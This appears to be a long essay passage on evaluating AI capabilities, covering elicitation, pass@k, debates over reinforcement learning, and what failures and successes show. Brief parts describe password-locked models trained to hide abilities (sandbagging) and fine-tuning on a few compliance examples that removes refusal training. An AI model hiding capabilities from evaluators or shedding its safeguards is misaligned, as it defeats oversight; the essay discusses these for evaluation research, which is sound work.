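However, a model can make plenty of attempts and still get too much credit. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model knows the answers to 60 and guesses the other 40 at random, getting 10 of them right, so it scores 70 per cent. The evaluator then rewords each question three times and discards those on which the model's answer changes. A random guess has only a 1 in 64 chance of staying the same throughout, so she discards nearly all of the 40, and the model scores about 100 per cent on the questions that are left.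 A student who guessed on 40 questions because he didn't know the answers would have tried and failed, and nobody would remove those questions from his exam.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting both how many questions the model tried (about 60 per cent) and how many of those it got right (nearly all). Readers can then decide whether the 40 per cent it didn't try look like refusals or ignorance.

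A model that never tries is the counterpart of Lehrer's man with the red sweets. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model trained to refuse to write hate speech whatever the prompt. It may be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet they are inclined to say that it has lost the ability. They suggest using Mandelkern and colleagues' idea of a practically available action, and measuring availability by the probability that the model produces some text that would count as the action. This gives a sensible result for the model that always refuses, since the probability is zero or close to it. But it also makes a model's ability depend on how likely the model is to try, and the conditional definition was meant to keep the two separate.

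### What behaviour leaves open

Harding and Sharadin offer the two-part test as one way of applying their definition. They acknowledge that it cannot distinguish between two abilities that lead to the same behaviour under all background conditions. They also acknowledge that it assumes someone can change a prompt in both relevant and irrelevant ways, which may be impossible for a very specific task.

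Proving the theorem about primes that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 is a specific task, and a model could have memorised the proof from a textbook. An evaluator might ask instead about primes that leave a remainder of 5 on division by 6, where much the same argument works. If the model produces the old proof with the numbers carelessly replaced, it was probably reciting. But the failure only shows that the model can't adapt the argument. The original task was to prove one theorem, and a model that recites a correct proof every time seems able to do that. Harding and Sharadin similarly hold that Kevin could fairly claim to be able to detect Ming forgeries if he had memorised every vase there is.

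The evaluator therefore has to specify the wider task. If that task is adding two-digit numbers, a model that has memorised all 8,100 sums behaves exactly like one that calculates them. The two will probably differ on three-digit numbers, but these are outside the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers will sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

Beth Barnes, a researcher on AI evaluation, earlier proposed a different definition, under which a model can do X if a suitable prompt or some further training gets it to do X, or if it can do another task Y that requires X. The second condition is useful when a model never does X on request. For example, a model that declines to answer sums but does long multiplication correctly can presumably add, because long multiplication involves adding.

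The weak point of this definition is the word "requires". An evaluator who sees only prompts and outputs cannot be certain that the model used X to get to Y. A model that always picks the cheaper of two shopping baskets might be adding up the prices, or making rough estimates that are good enough for those baskets. It might also do a larger calculation from which the two totals follow, without working them out separately. To rule out these alternatives, the evaluator would again have to look inside the model.

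Barnes's definition also counts skills that a model uses but cannot report. A person who uses where a ball will land to catch it may be very bad at pointing to the spot beforehand. A model in that position has the ability under Barnes's definition but lacks the ability to *state* the answer under Harding and Sharadin's. The two definitions are compatible if one distinguishes "using X" from "outputting X". Which definition matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a tutor needs a model that can state answers, but someone who fears that a model could use a skill in its plans should not be reassured by its inability to explain that skill.

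### Reading a score

Suppose the evaluator has settled all this and has a score of 70 per cent. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that she still cannot treat it as a measurement of capability until she says what she takes capability to be. They borrow several theories from the testing of people:

| Theory | What capability is | How it explains a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | average score on the questions | random error |
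| Item response theory | a hidden level of ability | the question was hard for that level, or bad luck |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | a set of separate skills | a necessary skill was missing, or a slip |
| Bayesian network | skills that depend on one another | a skill was missing, perhaps because an underlying one was |

Most benchmarks implicitly use the first theory. Under the second, the same score can imply different abilities, depending on how difficult the questions are. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A model that gets 70 per cent on questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 0.85. If it gets 70 per cent on questions of difficulty 2, its ability is about 2.85.

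All four theories treat errors as random, which Jo and Wilson think is reasonable for people but not for language models, whose results shift systematically with the wording. They therefore add a term for wording. In the first theory, the score on question i becomes

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying score on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. They assume that the wording effects average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking. A benchmark usually words each question in only one way, so nobody can tell from the score how much is due to θ and how much to s. A score of 70 per cent might come from an underlying 80 and unhelpful wording, or from an underlying 60 and helpful wording.

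Jo and Wilson tested how much a question's wording affects accuracy, using 20 rewordings of each question. They gave seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, eight tasks, such as finding the longer of two words and recognising sarcasm. A model's accuracy with the original wording differed from its average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. For individual questions, accuracy with one wording typically differed from the question's average by 10 to 50 points. On questions about causes, the smaller of two Qwen models scored higher with the original wording, as did the smaller of two Gemma models, but the larger model in each pair scored higher with the rewordings.

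The same outputs also led to different conclusions about what a model could or couldn't do, depending on the theory used to interpret them. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its ability score under item response theory was lower on the task with the easier questions. Several models were poor at recommending films. Under the diagnostic model, this could only count as weak social reasoning. The network included world knowledge as a further skill, so much of the poor performance counted as a lack of knowledge instead, and the models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

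Jo and Wilson also ran a smaller test on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five rewordings of each question. The differences were about 0 to 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat larger for graduate-level science questions. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so the exact figures may not apply to them. But where a model's answers do depend this much on wording, Harding and Sharadin's test, applied strictly, would discard many genuine failures and some successes, because it requires the output to stay the same after an irrelevant change.

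One might object that engineers use benchmarks for quick comparisons and don't need a theory. Jo and Wilson answer that even a quick comparison relies on assumptions about which differences are noise. The objection seems fair when a team is choosing between two versions of its own model, but much less fair when a company announces that its model can reason.

Voudouris and colleagues compare an average benchmark score to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight odd indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and reporting 62.5 per cent because five of them reacted. They think item response theory, as people usually apply it to AI, doesn't measure capability either. It estimates a question's difficulty from how many models fail it, and a model's ability from which questions it passes, so adding stronger models to the comparison can change the estimate for a model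 that has stayed the same.

In their view a capability is a disposition whose probability of showing itself varies with the demands of the task. The evaluator should decide in advance what makes a task demanding, vary that, and record how the probability of success changes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) similarly refuses to call a score a capability unless the evaluation takes the demands or difficulty of the tasks into account. For addition, one obvious demand is the length of the numbers. Suppose a model gets these results (again invented):

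| Digits in each number | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
| 6 | 90% |
| 12 | 40% |

The model's average is 76 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, and 92 per cent if four fifths of the questions have two digits and the rest are divided equally. The table is the same in both cases, so it avoids some of the trouble that Manley and Wasserman had with weighting different falls. An evaluator can also use it to make a reasonable guess about nine-digit numbers, which she has not tested.

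This works well for sums because anyone can count digits. But Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for a language model. Proof length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a short proof may depend on an idea that is very hard to find.

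## Whether elicitation finds an ability or creates it

When elicitation raises a model's score from 10 to 80 per cent, either the model could already do the task or elicitation gave it the ability.

### Being able and being able to learn

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, distinguishes two senses in which a person is potentially a "knower". Someone who has never studied anything is a potential knower because human beings are the kind of creature that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar but isn't thinking about it is also a potential knower, but only has to use what they have learned. Bowin, in *Aristotle on ‘First Transitions’ in De Anima II 5*, calls the change from being able to know to knowing a "first transition", and contrasts it with the change from knowing to contemplating. Aristotle thinks that whatever leads someone to use knowledge they already have should not be called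 teaching; "elicitation" would be a reasonable name for it.

The same distinction applies to things without minds. An unmagnetised iron bar can't pick up pins, but it would become able to if someone stroked it with a magnet. C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), treated such cases as higher-order dispositions. The bar lacks the disposition to attract pins but has a disposition to acquire it.

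Higher-order dispositions are very easy to have. If chemists can turn coal tar into artificial silk through a long series of steps, then coal tar has a high-order disposition to acquire every disposition of the silk. An untrained language model with random weights is likewise disposed to acquire every ability that training could give a model of its design. So saying that a model "could do it with further training" means very little unless one specifies how much training and on what material.

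### What each method changes

If the model is only its weights and the fixed procedure for using them, most methods of elicitation leave it as it was:

| Method | What changes | What may come from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | the stimulus | a hint |
| Worked examples in the prompt | the stimulus | the rule for solving the problems |
| More room to reason | the surroundings, and then the stimulus | usually nothing |
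| Tools | the surroundings | whatever the tool does |
| Repeated attempts | what counts as success | someone who can pick out the right answer |
| Further training | the thing tested | whatever the training material contains |

Worked examples can clarify what kind of answer is wanted, or they can give a model an ability it lacked. A few sums with their answers mostly show the model that the evaluator wants a bare number. But suppose the evaluator invents an operation, a ◊ b = 3a − b, and gives ten examples of it without stating the rule. A model that then works out 7 ◊ 4 could not do so before seeing the examples, although it could already pick up a simple rule from examples. It loses the rule when the conversation ends, because its weights have not changed.

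Giving a model more room to reason is the elicitation method least open to the objection that it creates the ability. The limit on the length of the reply is part of the model's surroundings, and the model itself writes each step that it then continues from. Similarly, a person who can multiply four-digit numbers only on paper can still multiply them, since they do all the working themselves.

Giving a system a tool can create an ability rather than find one, for a reason that Liu (2026) sets out mathematically in *LLM Capability Limits*. Suppose somebody tosses two coins and asks a system whether they landed the same way up, but tells it how only one of them landed. However long the system reasons, it will be right half the time. If it can look up the other coin, it can be right every time. In Liu's terms, reasoning and searching realise more of a capability that the system's information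 and tools already support, whereas new information and new tools can change the capability itself. A document search may do either, depending on whether it sorts through material the system already has or brings in new information.

Further training is the hard case because it changes the weights. It resembles Martin's electro-fink, which made a dead wire live whenever someone tested it. But not every change to the weights seems to create a new ability. If a model trained to refuse starts to write elaborate malicious software after further training on twenty short examples of compliance, it didn't learn to program from those examples.

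In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation methods on language models that certainly had the ability in question. They trained the models to show certain capabilities only in response to a password, then tried to bring them out without it. According to a summary of the paper, further training worked best. Giving the model worked examples and writing the beginning of its answer were both moderately effective, while directly altering its internal activity was not effective. So training can uncover an ability that is already there, but it can also teach a new one, and an evaluator would therefore want a way to look for the ability before training the model. The obvious way is to let the model try many times.

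### At least one success in k attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, which researchers call *pass@k*, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This grows quickly with k:

| Chance of success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
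| p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts therefore has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But a program that guesses blindly among 1,000 possible answers has the same chance in 1,000 attempts. This matters because many of the studies below use problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

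Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n attempts, where n is larger than k. If c of the n attempts were correct, they work out the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one. With two correct answers in ten attempts and k = 3, there are 120 ways to draw three attempts, of which 56 contain no correct answer. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. They then average these estimates over all the problems in the test.

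Which model has the higher average can depend on k. Suppose model A has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, while model B has an 80 per cent chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, A averages 5 per cent and B averages 64. With 100 attempts per problem, A averages 99 per cent and B averages 80. B is the more useful model, but only A ever solves the other 20 problems.

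### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. To make it better at mathematics or programming, they often continue with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the unsuccessful ones less probable. In a common version, how much an attempt's probability is adjusted depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This suggests that such training may only make more frequent what the base model already did occasionally.

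Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this suspicion on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, with the same prompts for both, no worked examples and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. For one model with 7 billion weights, tested on competition problems it had not trained on, the percentages solved were as follows:

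| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of training | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the score on one attempt but lowered the score on 256 attempts, much as if model A were turning into model B. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did, and missed four that the starting model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning abilities of the trained models come from the base model and stay within its limits. *Distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts.

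In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that many of the base models' late successes are lucky, because a model can reason badly and still reach the right number. They therefore count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had another language model judge each one several times and checked some of its verdicts themselves. They compared a base model of 32 billion weights with a trained version. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data predate those problems.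 The difference was small on two easier sets of problems, and there was no improvement on a set that included a lot of physics.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest primary-school problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. For the hardest AIME problems they found one for five out of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. These checks are careful but small. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a model can't pass a good set of tests by luck.

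The judge in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have accepted some bad solutions or rejected some good ones. If it accepts one bad solution in twenty, a base model that reaches the right answer to a problem ten times by bad reasoning has a 40 per cent chance of getting credit at least once. Such errors would help the base model catch up, so they can't explain why it stayed behind. But the judge may also have rejected sound reasoning that the base model set out untidily, which would widen the gap. Wen and colleagues also prove that this kind of training makes correct reasoning more frequent, assuming that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. This is compatible with what Yue and colleagues say, since training can only reinforce correct reasoning if the model already produces it some of the time.

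Others thought the training had been too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* suggests that earlier experiments may have kept to one subject and stopped before the models had begun to explore, though it acknowledges some loss on pass@k. However, it is hard to tell which solutions are new to an ordinary base model, because its training data are enormous and may well have contained similar ones.

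### Experiments with known ingredients

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace a string of letters with a single letter, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They first trained the model only on chains of single steps. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter. It was rewarded only for the right final letter, and a length limit left no room to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

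With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 easiest problems and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from those groups within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine steps. For instance, it replaced "bae" directly with "a", a valid shortcut that never appeared as a single step in its original training data. The shortcuts appeared gradually, and the model reused them on new problems.

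A larger model, with 4 billion weights, gave a similar result on logic circuits. Researchers taught it to make single simplifications and then applied reinforcement learning. In four groups of 40 circuits, ordered by increasing difficulty, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts per circuit. Its starting version had failed to solve nearly all of these circuits in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that the training had never called for, in 7 of the 9 circuits where this was tested.

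It is tempting to conclude that the base model's chance of success was zero. But if p were 1 in 10,000, the model would still fail 1,024 times in a row about 90 per cent of the time, and a training run may include far more attempts than that. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows how much these rare successes matter. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit (dropping any carry). The models carried out either operation almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems they never once combined the two correctly. The same reinforcement learning then had these effects on the percentage of problems solved on one attempt:

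| Model and earlier training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, both operations | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, both operations | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen3, both operations and 100 examples of combining them | 6 | 45 |
| Gemma, both operations and 100 examples of combining them | 55 | 98 |

Qwen3 and Gemma had looked exactly alike in tests before training. When Qu went back to the records, they showed that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough. Testing skills separately can also mislead. Some models trained on the adding operation only inside combinations failed almost every time when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

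Qu concludes that one can't sensibly ask whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without specifying the model and the task. If the model already produces complete solutions fairly often, training mostly makes them more frequent. If the model has the component skills but rarely combines them, training can teach it to do so, provided that the model occasionally succeeds. If the model lacks a component skill, it probably needs other training first.

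Most of the other results from 2026 fit this account. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) finds that for counting, colours and similar skills, an image model could already satisfy 347 of 353 prompts within 32 attempts, and training barely changed that figure. For spatial relations, such as putting one object to the left of another, the share of prompts it could satisfy rose from 69 to 100 per cent. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the order of training. It raised a partly trained base model's scores on both 1 and 32 attempts at school mathematics problems when applied directly, but mainly made existing successes more frequent when applied after training on written solutions. *KARL* (2026) finds improvement at every number of attempts for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

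Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the problems from which a model learns nothing because it always fails. In each of three rounds, they identified problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the score on 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. But the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved. The models also did not find everything by themselves, since a stronger model supplied some of the solutions.

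Rewards alone may have limits. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, any method that learns only whether final answers are right may need exponentially many checks to improve significantly on the base model. Large improvements are still possible in easier cases, as the artificial language shows.

### Occasional success and ability

Part of the dispute is about the word "ability". Like UNIFORM, the program that picks fragments at random, an untrained base model usually has some chance of writing any proof that fits within its length limit, though sampling methods that drop the least probable fragments can reduce that chance to zero for some proofs. If having an ability only required that success be possible, training would never create one.

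On the success view of ability, which requires success in a high enough proportion of cases, a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can't solve it, just as the hopeless darts player can't hit the bull. If training raises its success rate to 90 in a hundred, the model has gained an ability on this view, even if Yue and colleagues are right that every one of its solutions was already possible for the base model. They were asking whether training extends the range of problems a model could ever solve, which is a different and legitimate question. Their use of pass@k to mark the "boundary" of a model's abilities makes the two questions easy to confuse.

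It also matters who or what picks out the successes. If the task is to write a proof in a form that software can check, and p is 0.01, then a base model with a proof checker and 1,000 attempts will almost always produce a correct proof, so the combination has the ability. But repeated attempts don't help a patient who needs advice if nobody can tell the one good answer from the 99 bad ones.

### How much training it took

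Further training can both find and create abilities, so one might try to tell the two apart by how much training is needed. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured this by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained for the task. Training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. They found the same pattern across tasks, model sizes and model families.

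A rough calculation shows why this is good evidence that much of the skill was already there. If each weight is 16 bits, 100 weights can hold 200 bytes, or about two sentences of plain text. Two sentences are too few to explain algebra to a reader who knows no mathematics. But 10,000 weights can hold 20,000 bytes, or over 3,000 words, which is enough for lecture notes. So the case for elicitation is weaker for the last part of the improvement than for the first.

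Donoway and colleagues suggest that such measurements might distinguish elicitation from teaching. A related paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), counts information instead of weights, proposing a measure, in bits, of how much useful information training stores in a model. It points out that before training, a model with a hidden capability may behave the same as a model without it. *Bits That Count* uses this measure and finds that when a capability is already present, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

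I doubt that any particular number marks the boundary. Donoway and colleagues fit a smooth S-shaped curve to their results, with no sudden jump where finding would turn into creating. Some new abilities also need very little information. Suppose a model can decode any message in which each letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, if someone tells it the number. There are only 25 possibilities, so fewer than 5 bits are enough to let it read a certain person's coded messages, which it could not do before. Conversely, a developer who wanted to hide an ability that a model already has might manage to make it hard to recover.

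The number of training examples is still useful for measuring how far a model is from being able to do something. People can check the claim "It can do this after training on twenty examples" even if they disagree about whether the model had the ability beforehand. The number is also what matters for safety. Somebody with little money or expertise could get dangerous instructions out of a model if twenty examples were enough, but would first have to obtain the data if it took a large collection of specialist examples.

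### What published papers report

To place a claim on this line, a reader has to know what the evaluators did. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Of the papers that tested such models, only 21.2 per cent reported in the full text whether reasoning was on, and 2.2 per cent did so in the abstract, the part most people read. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts gave the date of the test. Yet an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular models tested.

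Small handicaps can add up. In one of Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrations, nine separate choices, such as an older model, no tools and a poor prompt, each leave 90 per cent of the performance that a better choice would allow. Together they leave 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. This assumes that the effects are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor admit is a simplification. They also do not know how many of the papers would have reached a different result with newer models and better elicitation, because they did not repeat the tests. But a reader who learns from an abstract that "AI cannot diagnose" a certain disease often cannot find out whether the researchers had switched on the model's reasoning.

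## What successes and failures show about "can" and "cannot"

Someone who reads that "AI cannot diagnose" a disease is reading a much larger claim than someone who reads that a certain model diagnosed it. To see why, write W(e) for "the model reliably does the task when someone uses elicitation method e", where a method includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and anything else the evaluator may vary:

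- "It can" means ∃e W(e), or "there is a method e that works".
- "It cannot" means ∀e ¬W(e), or "every method e fails to work".

Finding one method that gets an AI system to do a task establishes "it can" and refutes "it cannot". A failed attempt establishes neither, because it rules out only one of very many possible methods. Both claims also depend on what counts as a method, and especially on how much further training is allowed.

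### Couplets that summon the Devil

In an appendix to one chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper considers the theory that there is a finite series of Latin elegiac couplets which, if someone pronounces it in the right way at a certain time and place, immediately makes the Devil appear, with two small horns and one cloven hoof.

A single appearance would verify the theory, but no observation could refute it. However many recitals fail, a believer can say that the speaker chose the wrong couplets, mispronounced them or stood in the wrong place. Some of Popper's positivist friends told him the theory was empirical but false. Popper also thought it false, but he asked what observation could have shown them this. He concluded that people must reject such a theory on other grounds, and he classed it as metaphysical.

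"Some prompt will get this model to prove the theorem" has the same form, and an evaluator whose prompts have all failed is in much the same position as the person reciting couplets. The number of prompts is at least finite, so an evaluator with unlimited time could check them all. But if the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to check in practice.

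The large number of possible prompts doesn't show that one of them would work. Popper's example is the theory that reciting certain couplets would summon the Devil. On some theories of probability, a large enough universe makes even this theory almost certain, because it has so many chances to be true. People still disbelieve it because they know roughly what sounds can do, not because anyone has tried many couplets. They know much less about what a prompt can make a language model do.

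By Popper's standards, "it cannot" is a better scientific hypothesis than "it can", because it rules out a great deal and a single success would refute it. But he also held that a hypothesis is supported only when it survives serious attempts to refute it. "This model cannot write the program" therefore gets some support if specialists spent a month trying to make the model write it and failed, but hardly any if someone asked once.

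### Two tests that disagree

Carnap's reduction sentences lead to the same asymmetry. Suppose an evaluator uses two of them to introduce the phrase "able to find the flaw in this program". Let Q3 mean that the model is able to find it. Let Q1 mean that someone gives the model a plain prompt, and Q2 that it then finds the flaw. Let Q4 mean that someone gives it special tools, and Q5 that it then finds the flaw:

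Q1 ⊃ (Q3 ≡ Q2)

Q4 ⊃ (Q3 ≡ Q5)

If the model fails with the plain prompt but succeeds with the tools, Q3 is both false and true, and the evaluator has contradicted herself. A physicist would have the same problem if the magnetic needle and the silver gave conflicting results about the current. These conflicts are very rare in physics but happen all the time when people test language models.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. (A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it.) With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent of them in one attempt and all of them when given several.

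To remove the contradiction, the evaluator can split each sentence back into its two halves and keep only the half that lets her infer ability from success. No test result can then lead to a contradiction, and she can add such a sentence for every new method anyone invents. But she can no longer infer inability from any of her tests. To do that, she would need a sentence that uses a different kind of test, as Carnap allowed, such as an examination of how the model works.

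She could also treat "able" as what Carnap later called a theoretical term. A failure would then count against the ability but not conclusively. The strength of the evidence would depend on how many failures there were and what caused them.

### A run of failures

Suppose a model attempts a task n times under one fixed set-up and fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the values of p that would make the run less than 5 per cent likely:

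1. (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) < ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p > 3/n, approximately.

Any success rate above about 3/n would therefore have produced at least one success in 95 per cent of such experiments. Statisticians express this by saying, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. The approximation is good even for quite small n:

| Failures in a row | Exact upper limit for p | 3/n |
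|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The attempts have to be independent. If an evaluator sends the same prompt a thousand times with the same random seed, she gets the same text each time, so her sample size is one.

The limit also applies only to the set-up that produced the failures. A thousand failures with a plain prompt are consistent with a success rate of 70 per cent when the model has tools. Counting methods instead of attempts doesn't solve this problem. If 30 different methods have failed, we could conclude that fewer than 10 per cent of methods work only if the evaluator had drawn her 30 at random from all the methods that people will ever use. But she tried the ones she knew about, and somebody may invent a working method next year. Even if fewer than 10 per cent of methods work, "it can" is true as long as one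 of them does.

The choice of tasks matters in a similar way. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but that real-world problems aren't drawn from it.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the 3/n bound still allows a success rate of nearly 0.3 per cent after 1,000 failures. At that rate, someone who makes another 1,000 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, by the formula for pass@k, and a million people who make one attempt each will succeed about 3,000 times. A student looking for a tutor can treat that rate as zero, but a developer can't if the worry is a single disaster.

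### When one success is enough

One success refutes "it never does this", but it doesn't always establish "it can", as Kenny's example of the darts player shows. Suppose a hopeless player hits the bull once in 1,000 throws on average and has thrown 2,000 darts. The chance of at least one hit is about 86 per cent, so we should expect a hit even from someone with no skill. A success is good evidence of ability only if it would have been unlikely without the ability, given the total number of attempts.

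In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days. If someone wrote the shorter version by guessing, with an even chance of getting each line right, the chance of getting every line right would be 0.5⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²²⁹⁰⁰, which is too small for anyone to succeed by luck, however many attempts they could make.

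Claude also cannot have memorised the proof, because none existed. One success is therefore enough to show the ability, since an unsolved problem rules out both luck and recall, the two explanations that make ordinary benchmark results so hard for evaluators to interpret.

The success is enough because the computer check leaves very little doubt that it is real. People still have to check the statement at the top of the file. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, about another proof in Lean, explains that the software confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what the paper says it means. For the Riemann hypothesis this is a small job, since mathematicians only have to compare a short definition with the one in their textbooks.

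We can't tell from one success how often the system would succeed at other problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from its models, according to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). With so many successes on different problems, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the models have a general ability to solve hard problems. But to calculate the proportion they solve, we would also need to know how many they tried and failed to solve.

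### Whose ability a guided proof shows

Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, at least until near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the success belongs to a mathematician, a model and a proof checker working together. In the formula's terms, there is a method e that works, and it includes guidance from a professional mathematician. The success doesn't show whether Claude would also have found a proof if a schoolchild had typed "Please prove the Riemann hypothesis".

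The natural way to divide the credit is to remove one contributor at a time. Mathematicians without AI had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, which suggests that Claude contributed something they lacked. But their failures, like anyone's, don't prove that they could never have done it without AI. To find out what the guidance contributed, we would have to run the same model without it, and again with guidance from someone less expert. Alpöge can't have supplied the whole answer, as a prompt with a table of sums does, because nobody had it. But a guide who doesn't know the answer can still contribute a good deal, for example by recognising which approaches aren't worth pursuing further.

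Other proofs needed less human help, or none. The proof that NDTV describes settles a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and the paper names an internal research version of Claude as its author and discoverer. This makes it more plausible that a model could have managed the Riemann hypothesis alone, but doesn't establish it, because the problem was different and the model may have been too.

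### Limiting the claim

People do know that some things cannot do certain tasks, so they must have better grounds than a string of failures. The most modest approach is to narrow the claim. A patient reader could settle whether any couplet in Ovid's surviving poems summons the Devil when read aloud in this room. An evaluator might report that none of twelve listed methods produced a working program in 1,000 attempts each, after four specialists had spent a month improving the prompts. Such a claim can be as well supported as most results in experimental science. It also stays true if somebody finds a thirteenth method that works, although people may then be less interested in it.

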